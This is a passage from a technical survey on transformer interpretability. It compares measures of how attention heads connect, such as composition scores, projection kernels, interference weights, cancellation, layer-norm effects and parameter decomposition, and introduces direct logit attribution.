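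Because what can be decoded depends on the decoder, a vector can also have effects that a standard probe would not lead us to expect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes in an image. They ran it on an image with two shapes and on another with only the first of them, then copied the shared shape's middle-layer activation from the two-shape run into the one-shape run. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though a linear probe decoded the count poorly from such activations. In the last layers, the probe's accuracy rose above 90%, but copying the activations no longer changed the answer. The pattern held across 20 pairs of images. The study used a single model on an artificial task, and a nonlinear decoder might have decoded the count in earlier layers.

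Sometimes a model uses a vector to compute something that no decoder could read from that vector alone. Suppose one head writes +1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on something unrelated to the text's language. A second head writes the same number if the text is in French and the opposite number if it isn't. The second head's output is then +1 half the time whether or not the text is in French, so every probe for French on that output alone would score at chance. But an MLP that reads both outputs can tell whether the text is in French by checking whether they agree, so the second head's output would be essential to the model's detection of French.

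### Whether representation already includes use

Some philosophers would also reject the split, since they think that being able to decode a property from an activation isn't enough for the activation to represent it. Harding proposes three criteria for representation: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. The first criterion amounts to requiring that a successful probe exists.

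Harding tests the second criterion with an intervention. It has to make the property harder to read for every plausible decoder that could stand in for the later components, while leaving readings of other properties roughly unchanged. The model's output then has to get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes both probabilities to 50%, that supports the claim of use. If the model switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may suffer, but the intervention has probably damaged something else. Nobody can check every plausible decoder and every other property, and Harding presents the test as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

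The third criterion is meant to explain errors. If a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then correcting only that property in its activations should improve its classification.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also requires a representation to carry information and play a causal role in behaviour, but drops the criterion of misrepresentation. For a driver who stays on the highways, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is as useful as a fully accurate one. Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas a representation should help explain behaviour across many tasks. That is a reasonable demand on a theory, but experiments on attention values always cover a particular set of prompts, so Harding's narrower claim is closer to what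 they can support. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise denies that high mutual information is enough, and requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what the state is about.

If these philosophers are right, "this value represents the country" is already a claim about use, and a probe can establish only part of it. Classifying the claim this way doesn't change the evidence it needs. After both objections, claims about content and claims about use still differ in what a researcher has to examine. Once she has named a decoder and a set of texts, she can test a claim about content without looking at anything after the vector. For a claim about use, she also has to examine the later components and find out how they would respond to a different vector. She still has a reason to decode first, because Harding's test requires her to predict how the output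 should change, and she needs a hypothesis about what the vector contains to do that.

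## Measuring weight overlap between writers and readers

Whether a component could receive a head's output depends only on the weights, so researchers can investigate it without running the model on any text. Multiplying an earlier head's output matrix by a later component's input matrix gives the direct connection between the two, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual weight:

virtual weight = W_in W_O

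For a later head, W_in is its query, key or value matrix. For an MLP it has one row per neuron, and for the unembedding it is W_U. If the product were zero, nothing the head writes could reach that reader directly, on any text. Trained weights don't give exact zeros, so researchers have to compare the product's size with how large it could be.

One could also examine the product entry by entry. If W_E is the matrix of token embeddings, W_in W_OV W_E gives how much each token would excite or inhibit each neuron if the head attended to it. For one head and one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, this matrix has about 150 million entries, and they leave out whatever earlier layers have added to the residual stream. A single number for each pair of components is easier to work with, although it hides a lot of detail.

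### The composition score

Let A be the OV matrix of an earlier head, and let M and N be the QK and OV matrices of a later one. Elhage and colleagues define one composition score for each of the later head's three inputs:

Q-composition score = ‖Mᵀ A‖ / (‖M‖ ‖A‖)

K-composition score = ‖M A‖ / (‖M‖ ‖A‖)

V-composition score = ‖N A‖ / (‖N‖ ‖A‖)

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first line has a transpose because in the attention score, x_tᵀ M x_s, the query side multiplies M from the left and the key side from the right. All three scores lie between 0 and 1, and doubling all of a head's weights leaves them unchanged.

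It helps to break each matrix into its singular directions. Any matrix takes in a set of perpendicular directions, multiplies each by a strength called a singular value, and writes the results along another set of perpendicular directions. A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 of each. The square of the composition score is then a weighted average:

score² = Σ_i Σ_j p_i q_j cos² θ_ij

Here θ_ij is the angle between the i-th direction that the later head takes in and the j-th direction that the earlier head writes. The weight q_j is the j-th direction's share of the earlier head's total squared strength, and p_i is the same for the later head. (*Talking Heads*, from 2024, looks for heads that communicate through only a few of these directions.)

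The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 1/d on average, so the weighted average in this formula is also 1/d, whatever the strengths are. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so two unrelated heads should score about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036.

The highest possible score depends on how each head's strength is distributed across its directions. If two heads use the same 64 directions, all with equal strength, then 64 of the 4,096 squared cosines are 1 and the rest are 0, so the score is 1/√64 = 0.125. A pair can reach 1 only if both heads put all their strength into a single shared direction. A score of 0.1 may therefore mean nearly complete overlap for one pair of heads and very little for another.

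### Composition in a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues computed these scores for the heads of a two-layer attention-only model. From each score they subtracted the average for random matrices of the same shapes, so zero meant chance-level overlap. Only K-composition stood out, and all of it came from one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. The second-layer heads that read its output through their keys were the induction heads. Most other heads scored much lower than random matrices, and Elhage and colleagues concluded that these heads worked roughly as they would in a one-layer model. They also found by ablation that V-composition mattered little in this model.

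The score has no sign, since M and −M give the same norm. A head that attended less to tokens preceded by the current token could therefore have the same K-composition score as an induction head, which attends more to them. To tell these apart, Elhage and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of the combined matrix that maps tokens to attention scores through the previous-token head. Positive eigenvalues suggest that a token raises attention to positions that follow the same token. The induction heads' eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive.

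The published diagram of the scores was wrong, however. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later attached a comment to explain the error, which came from a library they had written to speed up calculations. For K-composition, the numerator should be the norm of

W_Q(later)ᵀ W_K(later) W_O(earlier) W_V(earlier)

The library moved part of this product from one end to the other, for instance computing the norm of

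W_K(later) W_O(earlier) W_V(earlier) W_Q(later)ᵀ

Such a rearrangement preserves the trace and eigenvalues of a product but can change its Frobenius norm. The rearranged product is large when the earlier head copies information from the directions the later head uses for its query to the directions the later head uses for its keys. An induction head needs this copying to match a token with its earlier occurrence. The faulty diagram therefore highlighted the induction heads and filtered out other kinds of composition.

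In the corrected diagram, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on another head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah does not say in the comment whether most heads still score below random matrices.

Even if trained pairs score below the random baseline, this would be weak evidence that training has kept the heads apart, because a pair can score that low just by having uneven strengths. Random matrices of these shapes spread their strength almost evenly, so they score close to 1/√d nearly every time. But if two heads each put nearly all their strength into one direction, and the two directions are random, the score is the absolute value of one random cosine, which is smaller than 1/√d about 68% of the time.

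### Principal angles and the projection kernel

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose ignoring how strongly a head writes or reads each direction. They treat everything a head can write as one 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, and everything a later head's query, key or value matrix can read as a second. The overlap between the two subspaces depends on their principal angles.

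To find the first principal angle, take the unit vector from each subspace that brings the two vectors as close together as possible. The angle between them is θ₁. To find the second, do the same again using only vectors perpendicular to the ones already chosen, and continue until there are 64 angles. The projection kernel adds up their squared cosines:

kernel = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The kernel is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. If they share exactly five directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 5. In effect, it counts shared dimensions, and directions that partly align count as fractions.

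The kernel also equals the sum of cos² θ_ij over all pairs of singular directions, which is the formula for the squared composition score without its weights. For two random subspaces in GPT-2 small, each of the 64² terms averages 1/768, so the kernel should be about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3 out of 64. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive an approximation for the spread that gives a standard deviation of only about 0.11, so even a kernel of 6 would look extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But they advise against using the random distribution for significance tests, because even the kind of pairing closest to that distribution had a visibly different spread. Comparing pairs of heads with each other is safer.

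A small example shows how the two measures differ. A head writes two perpendicular directions, one with strength 10 and the other with strength 1. A reader takes in one of these directions and an unrelated one, both with equal strength. The head's two directions have 100/101 and 1/101 of its total squared strength, and the reader's have 1/2 each.

| Direction they share | Composition score | Projection kernel |
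|---|---|---|
| The strong one | √(1/2 × 100/101) ≈ 0.70 | 1 |
| The weak one | √(1/2 × 1/101) ≈ 0.07 | 1 |

The kernel ignores a tenfold difference in how much of the head's output would get through. This matters if the strong direction is active on ordinary text, but we can't tell whether it is, because the strengths come from the weights alone and the Frobenius norm treats every input direction as equally likely. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that activations in real transformers lie much more along some directions than others. If the stream rarely contains anything that activates the strong direction, most of what the head writes may lie along the weak one, and a composition score of 0.07 would understate the connection.

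The measures also use different matrices. The kernel for a link into a later head's queries uses only the earlier head's output matrix and the later head's query matrix. The composition score also uses the later head's key matrix, so a query direction counts for more if the keys respond strongly to it. This is reasonable, since a query affects attention only through its product with the keys.

Composition scores can also change when the model's behaviour does not. Researchers often simplify a model's weights before studying them, without changing its output, and Yamagiwa and colleagues found that this changed the scores substantially. In GPT-2 small, heads with larger norms also tended to have lower scores for links into values (rank correlation −0.39), although dividing by the norms should have removed differences in scale.

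The kernel avoids some of these problems because it ignores the size of the weights. Like the composition score, it stays the same if one rotates the whole residual stream. But both measures can change if one stretches the stream along one axis and adjusts every reader to compensate, because this can change the angles between subspaces. Leaving layer normalisation aside, the model still computes exactly what it did before.

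*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) uses a simpler measure related to the kernel. Its subspace matching score is the cosine between the two best-aligned vectors, one from each head's principal subspace, so it depends only on the first principal angle. The score is informative only when the subspaces are small, because even two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional residual stream contain a pair of vectors with a cosine of about 0.55.

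### An axiomatic definition

The blog post *Thoughts on Formalizing Composition* approaches the problem from the other end, starting with conditions that any measure of composition should meet. Let A be the matrix that writes and B the matrix that reads. The score C(A, B) should satisfy three axioms:

1. It is 1 exactly when B sends no output of A to zero, apart from the zero vector itself.
2. It is 0 exactly when B sends every output of A to zero.
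3. It rises smoothly as the overlap grows.

A simple formula meets the first two:

C(A, B) = 1 − dim(im A ∩ ker B) / dim(im A)

Here im A is the set of vectors that A can write, and ker B is the set of vectors that B sends to zero. The formula gives the fraction of the writer's dimensions that the reader does not discard. Its value changes in steps, so it fails the smoothness requirement.

The score also can't distinguish between heads in trained models. A head in GPT-2 small writes to 64 dimensions, while a later head's query matrix discards 768 − 64 = 704. Subspaces of these sizes in a 768-dimensional space almost never share a direction by chance, and training, which adjusts weights in small numerical steps, rarely makes them share one exactly. Nearly every pair of heads would therefore score 1. This happens because the first axiom counts a direction as fully received however weakly the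 reader responds to it. The post therefore drops the axioms for trained models and returns to singular values.

It also describes a refinement of the composition score by Nick Turner and Jack Strand:

score = ‖B A‖ / √(Σ_i σ_i(A)² σ_i(B)²)

The σ_i are the singular values of each matrix, from largest to smallest. The new denominator is the largest value the numerator could reach given the two sets of strengths. Two heads that use the same directions in the same order of strength now score 1, however many directions there are, so the score for the pair with 64 equal directions rises from 0.125 to 1. In the example with strengths 10 and 1, the refined scores are 0.995 and 0.0995, so the result still differs tenfold depending on which direction the heads share.

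### The two measures on GPT-2 small

Yamagiwa and colleagues first repeated the two-layer experiment on a publicly available attention-only model. They examined the two heads that attended most consistently to the previous token and the strongest induction head. The kernel was large for the links from both previous-token heads to the induction head's keys and small for every other pair. The composition score was large for only one of those links and fairly high for many other pairs.

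GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs consisting of a head in one layer and a head in a later one. Over all pairs, the two measures largely agreed, with rank correlations of 0.885 for links into queries, 0.844 for keys and 0.866 for values. Among only the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fell to −0.251, −0.110 and 0.186, respectively.

A researcher would investigate the top pairs first, so the choice of measure matters a good deal. However, part of the drop in correlation comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair could enter the set by scoring high on just one measure, and including such pairs lowers the correlation between any two measures that agree imperfectly.

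To judge which ranking was better, Yamagiwa and colleagues needed heads with known functions. They took most of their labels from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, who had found the circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the unrepeated name in the two-name task Adhikari later used. In that circuit, "name mover" heads copy the answer to the end of the sentence, and "S-inhibition" heads change the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled more previous-token and induction heads themselves, for a total of 36 labelled heads out of the model's 144.

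Some of the links with the highest kernels matched this circuit well. The top 20 links into queries included links from an S-inhibition head in layer 8 to a name mover in layer 9 and to two backup name movers in layer 10. The top links into keys included links from previous-token heads to induction heads. The composition score's top links more often involved unlabelled heads in early layers, and many joined heads in distant layers, such as 1 and 11.

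To compare the measures numerically, they ranked all the pairs by each measure and checked how early the labelled heads appeared. The results below are areas under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. A random ranking would score about 0.25, because a quarter of the heads have labels.

| Measure | Links into queries | Links into keys | Links into values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 |
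| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 |
| Composition score from two matrices only | 0.245 | 0.359 | 0.305 |
| Linear CKA | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.328 | 0.269 | 0.428 |

The third row applies the composition score's formula to the same two matrices that the kernel uses, for example W_Q and W_O. The kernel still does much better on queries and somewhat better on keys, so its advantage there seems to come from ignoring the strengths. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity are general-purpose measures of how alike two matrices are.

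The kernel did little better than chance on links into values. Only one of its top 20 value links joined two labelled heads, and many of the others led into the same two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 11. Yamagiwa and colleagues found these links hard to interpret. The general-purpose measures did better, so the weights probably hold some information about value links that the kernel misses.

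The results were similar but weaker in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. The kernel had the best average in both (0.268 and 0.251, against 0.141 and 0.190 for the composition score), though other measures again did better on values.

This is an indirect test of whether a measure finds real connections. A link counted in a measure's favour if the heads in it had labels, even if nobody had shown that those two heads interact. A measure that joined a name mover to the wrong previous-token head would not score lower for it. Most of the labels also come from one narrow task, so a correctly identified link that matters only for arithmetic or punctuation would count as a mistake. Even a real overlap may be an interference weight, which connects two components without helping the model. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that the composition score may capture relationships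 the labels don't include, and suggest repeating the test on other tasks with known circuits.

The kernel also missed connections that Wang and colleagues had reported. Even the top 30 links of each kind included none from the heads that detect repeated names to the keys of the S-inhibition heads, because the kernels there were small. A researcher who used the kernel to choose which readers to examine would have overlooked these connections.

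On the other hand, the rankings helped Yamagiwa and colleagues find a head that nobody had labelled. Head 7 in layer 4 had unusually high kernels with the outputs of many earlier heads, through its values, and with the inputs of many later ones. They guessed that it might be an identity head, which attends to its own position and passes on what it finds there, and its attention patterns confirmed the guess. But the residual stream already carries the same information forward, so it is unclear what the head contributes.

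All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters. Newer architectures that use grouped-query attention pose another difficulty. An earlier head's output has the same kernel with the keys and values of every later head in a group, so the kernel can't show which of those heads uses the output.

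## Why weight overlap does not settle use

Two components can have a high composition score or projection kernel and still never affect each other on real text. Low overlap does not rule out an effect either, because a component can change the model's predictions by writing to directions that the unembedding barely reads. A component's effect depends on the model's input and on what else is in the residual stream, and a product of two weight matrices includes neither.

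### Interference weights

Models represent many more features than the residual stream has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A stream with 256 dimensions has room for only 256 perpendicular directions, so if a model gives each of 4,096 features its own direction, some of them must overlap. However training arranges them, the root-mean-square cosine between two of them is at least 0.06, and some pairs will overlap much more. Among 4,096 random directions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.22 with it.

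The weights will therefore contain some fairly large connections between unrelated components. These are called interference weights. An interference weight is a virtual weight that connects interpretable components but is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Training can't set one to zero on its own, because each virtual weight is a product of parameters that many other virtual weights share.

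Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer small enough to expand completely. The model, trained at Anthropic, has 2.9 million parameters, a single layer with four attention heads and an MLP, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out layer normalisation so that every path would be a fixed product of matrices. They also trained a transcoder with 4,096 features, because MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder is a network that reproduces an MLP's output from its input using features that are mostly inactive.

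Multiplying out the weights between tokens, positions, features and next-token scores gave about 331 million virtual weights, roughly a hundred times the number of parameters. More than four-fifths of them run through the attention heads. Some of these measure how much a token would change a feature or a next-token score if a head attended to it, and others measure how much a pair of tokens would change a head's attention score.

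### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of these weights. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions on real text:

effectiveness(w) = ½ E[Var_p(a)] = ½ E[aᵀ F a], with F = diag(p) − p pᵀ

Here p is the model's probabilities for the next token, a lists what the weight w contributes to each token's score, and E is an average over positions in the training text. Var_p(a) is the variance of these contributions when each token counts in proportion to its probability, and F is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. The formula estimates the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the predictions with and without w. If a weight raised every token's score by the same amount, the variance would correctly be zero, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

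For a weight that feeds the score of a single token j, the formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is how active the source is. Only w² comes from the weights. The average depends on whether the source is active at moments when j is a plausible next token. Suppose a source is active on one token in a thousand, with s = 1. A weight of 2 from it to a token that then has a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has one of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is 130 times as much from a weight a quarter of the size.

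Turner and colleagues recomputed a feature's activation without a weight that feeds it. A contribution too weak to activate the feature, like the head's contribution to unit A, therefore counts as zero.

Turner and colleagues recall an earlier finding that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku connect source and target features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Anthropic researchers suggested at the time that these were interference weights, but had no further evidence. Counting joint activity can also mislead, because a source feature that keeps its target inactive is never active with it.

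The second property, helpfulness, is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss on average. It is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it makes them worse. Measuring it takes a lot of text, because a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate it for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

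### A large weight that only does harm

The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". Three paths contribute to the prediction of "E". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total when the model adds the scores.

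The largest direct weight from "IN" to any next token points to "utions". In the whole training set, "utions" never follows "IN". When a token j is not the correct one, removing a weight to it changes the loss by

log(1 − p_j (1 − e^(−sw)))

which is below zero whenever s and w are positive. Removing the weight from "IN" to "utions" would therefore lower the loss every time "IN" occurs. It does little damage, because other paths push the score of "utions" down far enough that the token stays improbable. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

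Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size moves "utions" far down the list and "E" up to second place, behind "T". The other top entries are also upper-case word endings, which makes sense for a token that occurs mostly in capitalised text.

### How far size predicts usefulness

Size was only weakly related to helpfulness among the direct weights from "IN". One reason is that the sizes don't differ much, with a median about a third of the largest. Effectiveness, by contrast, ranges over ten orders of magnitude, with a median 10,000 times smaller than its maximum.

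A feature's largest weights are sometimes the useful ones and sometimes not. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress Latin-script tokens such as " European". The large positive weights improve the predictions, and ranking by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are for tokens in Arabic script, and those weights are ineffective and harmful. We could guess whether each feature's largest weights were useful because the features have recognisable meanings, but we could not have told from the sizes of the weights.

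Effectiveness is also an imperfect filter. For the French feature, some of the most harmful weights stayed near the top of the list because they were also fairly effective. But across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the random sample, the combined benefit of the helpful weights was about 13 times the combined harm of the others.

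Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. The complete model's loss on held-out text was 3.38 nats per token, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss much more. Most of the connections are therefore dispensable, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights. Almost half of the sampled weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect measure might not leave a short list. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units, and that describing the same computation in better units would take fewer connections.

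The model is also very different from the ones people use. It was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so more training might have removed some of the interference. It has no later attention heads, so the output of its heads goes only to the MLP and the unembedding. The experiment therefore shows that large virtual weights can be useless or harmful, but it does not measure how often this happens between two attention heads. Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of compute even at this size, and Turner and colleagues don't expect either measure to scale well to frontier models, except perhaps for weights that feed the next-token scores directly.

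### Contributions that cancel

A connection can be large and active and still make little difference because another path cancels it. One feature in the same model activates on newlines in blocks of code that list declarations. Its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, which suggests it detects where a token is. But position information reaches it directly and through the attention heads. When Turner and colleagues plotted one contribution against the other across 271 texts, the slope was −0.993, so a rise in one went with an almost equal fall in the other. Together they never supplied more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to activate.

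The feature depends on attention to tokens typical of code, such as "public" and ");". Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of input from this attention, but the other whitespace tokens have strong negative direct weights to the feature, which usually keep it from activating on them. The newline's direct weight is positive but weak, so a search for large positive weights would miss it.

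Large models also have a lot of cancellation. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up what individual MLP neurons and single dimensions of attention heads contribute to the score of the token a model predicts. Across 18 models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, the contributions that lowered the score typically totaled seven times the net result. In the model Oskin studied most closely, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net result, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values.

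The inputs to single neurons cancelled even more. About a dozen earlier components supplied 90% of a neuron's net input, but reaching 90% of the unsigned total took many thousands. Composition scores and projection kernels have no sign, so they can't show which of two strong connections would offset the other.

### Comparing directions in different bases

Researchers often translate the writer's and reader's directions into tokens to find out what a connection is about. This can give wrong results because the same token corresponds to different directions at different depths. Oskin calls the set of directions at a given depth a frame.

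Oskin built a separate table of token directions for each layer. To get the entry for "coffee", for example, one places the token at the same position in many texts, records the input to that layer's MLP each time, and averages:

E_ℓ[t] = average over contexts c of z_ℓ(c, t)

Here z_ℓ(c, t) is the MLP's input at layer ℓ when token t stands in context c. The table needs no training.

Oskin could identify a neuron's strongest inputs from its weights much more accurately with the layer's own table than with the unembedding. For each neuron, Oskin substituted 512 common tokens and found the eight that activated it most. Comparing the neuron's input weights with the unembedding recovered 7% of those eight tokens, and comparing them with the table recovered 58.9%, where chance would give 1.6%. The advantage was limited to the strongest inputs, and the method did worse than chance for a list of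 256 tokens. It worked better for single dimensions of a head's value vector, probably because no activation function comes between the value matrix and its output.

The same problem nearly hid the connections between components. When Oskin scored the writers through the unembedding and the readers through their own layer's table, the two sides appeared unrelated, with a correlation of −0.02 against a random control. When both sides used the reader's table, the correlation for the same connections was +0.28, and they beat a random control of the same size in 76% of cases. Ablation confirmed the connections. Removing a neuron's eight strongest sources reduced its activation to 34% of the original, while removing eight random earlier components left it unchanged.

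This error affects how researchers interpret the product W_in W_O. For instance, a researcher who multiplies a middle layer's weights by the token embeddings may wrongly conclude that two components have nothing in common. The product itself is unaffected, because both matrices use the coordinates of the residual stream and a vector keeps its coordinates once a component has added it.

Oskin found that, even in the right basis, a ranking couldn't separate real sources from what he called siblings. Two components that read the same information will be active on the same tokens even if neither writes anything to the other. Oskin used two methods to predict which tokens would activate a neuron. The first used earlier components whose output aligned with the neuron's input weights, and the second used those whose input weights resembled the neuron's own. Both worked about equally well in the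 main model. But when Oskin deleted 24 random earlier components, only the first method predicted how much the neuron's activation on each token would change. Weight overlap contained the right information in this case, but Oskin needed the ablation to show this.

### Effects without overlap

A component can affect a later component even if their weights don't overlap, because layer normalisation divides by the spread of the whole residual stream. If the first component's output increases that spread, everything else in the stream is scaled down before the later component receives it.

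Suppose the residual stream has length 10 just before the unembedding, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 in a direction that the unembedding maps to zero. The stream's length is now 12.5, and (leaving aside the subtraction of the mean) normalisation reduces every next-token score to 80% of what it was. Two tokens that had scores of 5 and 3 now have 4 and 2.4. Their order stays the same, but the probability of the first, counting only these two tokens, falls from 88% to 83%. The neuron has this effect even though its virtual weights to the tokens are all zero, and so is its projection kernel with the unembedding.

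In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work in roughly this way. The unembedding has a set of directions to which it responds only very weakly, its effective null space. For each neuron in the last layer, they computed the share of its output that lies there:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

The columns of V₀ are the directions the unembedding responds to least, and w_out is the vector the neuron writes. A value near 1 means that the unembedding barely responds to the neuron's output. The neurons with the highest values had the largest effects through normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. They called them entropy neurons because entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a model's predictions are.

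Both models are now obsolete, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) later tested the mechanism more directly by comparing the original GPT-2 Medium with a version that has no layer normalisation. In the original, ablating the three strongest of these neurons lowered the entropy of the predictions by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without normalisation, ablating them changed neither. Fine-tuning alone does not explain the difference, because a fine-tuned copy that kept its normalisation still showed the effect, though more weakly.

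These experiments concern MLP neurons and the final prediction, but the algebra is the same for an attention head's output. The model also normalises the stream before every later head. If an earlier head lengthens the stream at a token without adding anything that a later head's query matrix reads, the later head's query there still shrinks, so its attention scores become more alike and it spreads its attention more evenly. A low overlap score doesn't rule out this effect, though we don't know how large it is in current models.

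### Choosing weights by whether one can remove them

One reply to all this is to stop asking which weights overlap and ask which ones the model needs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues do this by parameter decomposition, the method behind the labelled pieces of value and output matrices mentioned earlier. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that they call subcomponents:

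W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

A second network learns to give every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with g = 0 should be removable there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output, and one with g = 1 should not. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1 and compare the model's output with the original. They choose some numbers at random and optimise others to find the most damaging combination. Training favours decompositions that preserve the output in these tests with as few important subcomponents as possible.

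The unimportant subcomponents must be removable in any combination, which is stricter than being removable all at once. If two subcomponents cancel, like units C1 and C2, removing only one changes the output but removing both does not, so the method has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important at any one token. In the second attention layer, most query and key subcomponents had weights in several heads. One query-key pair produced attention to recent tokens in most of the heads. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of the heads that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect. A score that compares one head with another would divide this one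 behaviour among several pairs of heads.

Another query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seem", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". Those words activate matching key subcomponents, which combine with the query subcomponent to direct attention back to them. After "she" or "they", the query subcomponent is just as active but has little effect on attention because no matching key subcomponent is active. Its weights and activation would not show this difference.

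The method can also trace how a value affects a prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In the last attention layer, a value subcomponent carries information about gender from "princess" to "lost", where an output subcomponent adds it to the residual stream. Removing the output subcomponent changes the top prediction to "his".

Just six subcomponents, including these two, could produce "her" with a probability of 0.895, but this explanation was misleadingly simple. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a damaging way to restore some of the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. They also selected a set of 150 subcomponents to withstand such searches, but the probability of "her" could still fall to 0.443 with that set.

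The decomposition as a whole has the same weakness. A 20-step search for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents changed the output moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps the divergence was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, since a long enough search can exploit random interference among weights that the model isn't really using. They haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

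The products of subcomponents in different layers are also virtual weights, and Turner and colleagues expect them to show similar interference. A large connection between two subcomponents may therefore be meaningless, even if both were selected by ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues also found a pair that directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, but they note that explaining why the model moves this information would require knowing how later components use the values. They have not yet studied how subcomponents interact across attention layers, where one head's output would change what a later head attends to or moves.

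## Tracing a head's output through real inputs

Weights show what a reader could receive. To measure what it receives on a particular text, a researcher runs the model once, records what each component adds to the residual stream, and multiplies those outputs by the reader's weights. Because the stream is a sum, this divides the reader's input into shares, one per component. The shares add up exactly or almost exactly if the researcher holds quantities such as attention weights or the layer normalisation divisor at their values from that run. Testing what the full model would do without one of the shares requires running it again with something changed.

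### Direct logit attribution

The simplest version takes the unembedding as the reader. Direct logit attribution measures how much a component adds to the score, or logit, of one possible next token:

contribution of c to token y = d_yᵀ c, with d_y = g ⊙ (W_U[y] − average row of W_U) / ρ

Here c is the vector the component added at the position of the prediction, and W_U[y] is the unembedding's row for y. The final normalisation has a learned scale g and a divisor ρ, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fixing ρ at its value from the actual run makes the normalisation linear, so the contributions of all the components and the embedding add up to the final score. Subtracting the average row prevents a component from getting credit for raising every token's score equally. To compare two answers, one can use the difference between their rows instead.

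For an attention head, one can also divide the contribution among the source tokens:

contribution of the value at s to token y = a_ts d_yᵀ W_O v_s

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these shares over stretches of the prompt to compare how much two sources of text contribute to the next token.

Layers can contribute differently to an output even when attention weights are nearly the same. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models that had been told not to use a certain word. Their attention to the instruction was about the same whether they avoided the word or used it anyway. But the attention layers' contributions to the word's score differed between the two cases, and the MLPs' contributions differed even more.

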